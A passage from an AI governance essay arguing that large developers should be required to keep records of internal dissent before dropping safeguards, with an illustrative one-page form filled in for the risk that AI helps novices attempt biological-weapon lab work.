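Companies have a reason not to write down their doubts. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later be used against the company in court. A company that records a dissent before dropping a safeguard runs the same risk. If the law required such records from every large developer, candid companies would no longer be at a disadvantage, and a court could compare one company's reasons with another's.

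The record should be short enough that people will fill it in and specific enough that someone else could check it. METR's example framework already has places for a changelog and for the events that prompt a new assessment, so a company could attach a one-page record to the changelog for each scenario it reviews.

The example below shows how a developer might complete the form in December 2026 for the scenario in which AI helps novice biologists. On the evidence so far, the developer shouldn't retire this scenario, and the form is just as useful for recording the reasons to keep it. The owner and the dissent are invented.

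| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | AI makes novices much more likely to succeed at the laboratory work behind a biological weapon |
| Failed link | None refuted; a clear benefit in the laboratory was not found with the models of mid-2025 |
| Evidence | Active Site trial: 4 of 77 novices finished the core tasks with AI and 5 of 76 without it, which leaves a doubling possible |
| New status | Unchanged: tracked category |
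| Safeguards kept | Filter on weapons content, and controls against theft of the model |
| Expiry date | Late October 2026, already past; find a newer test or move back toward the earlier estimate |
| Triggers | Raise the estimate if AI adds 15 points to success in a new trial; lower it if a trial rules out a doubling |
| Owner | Head of biological risk proposes changes; chief financial officer approves them |
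| Dissent | One reviewer prefers the watch list and predicts that a trial with 2026 models will rule out a doubling |
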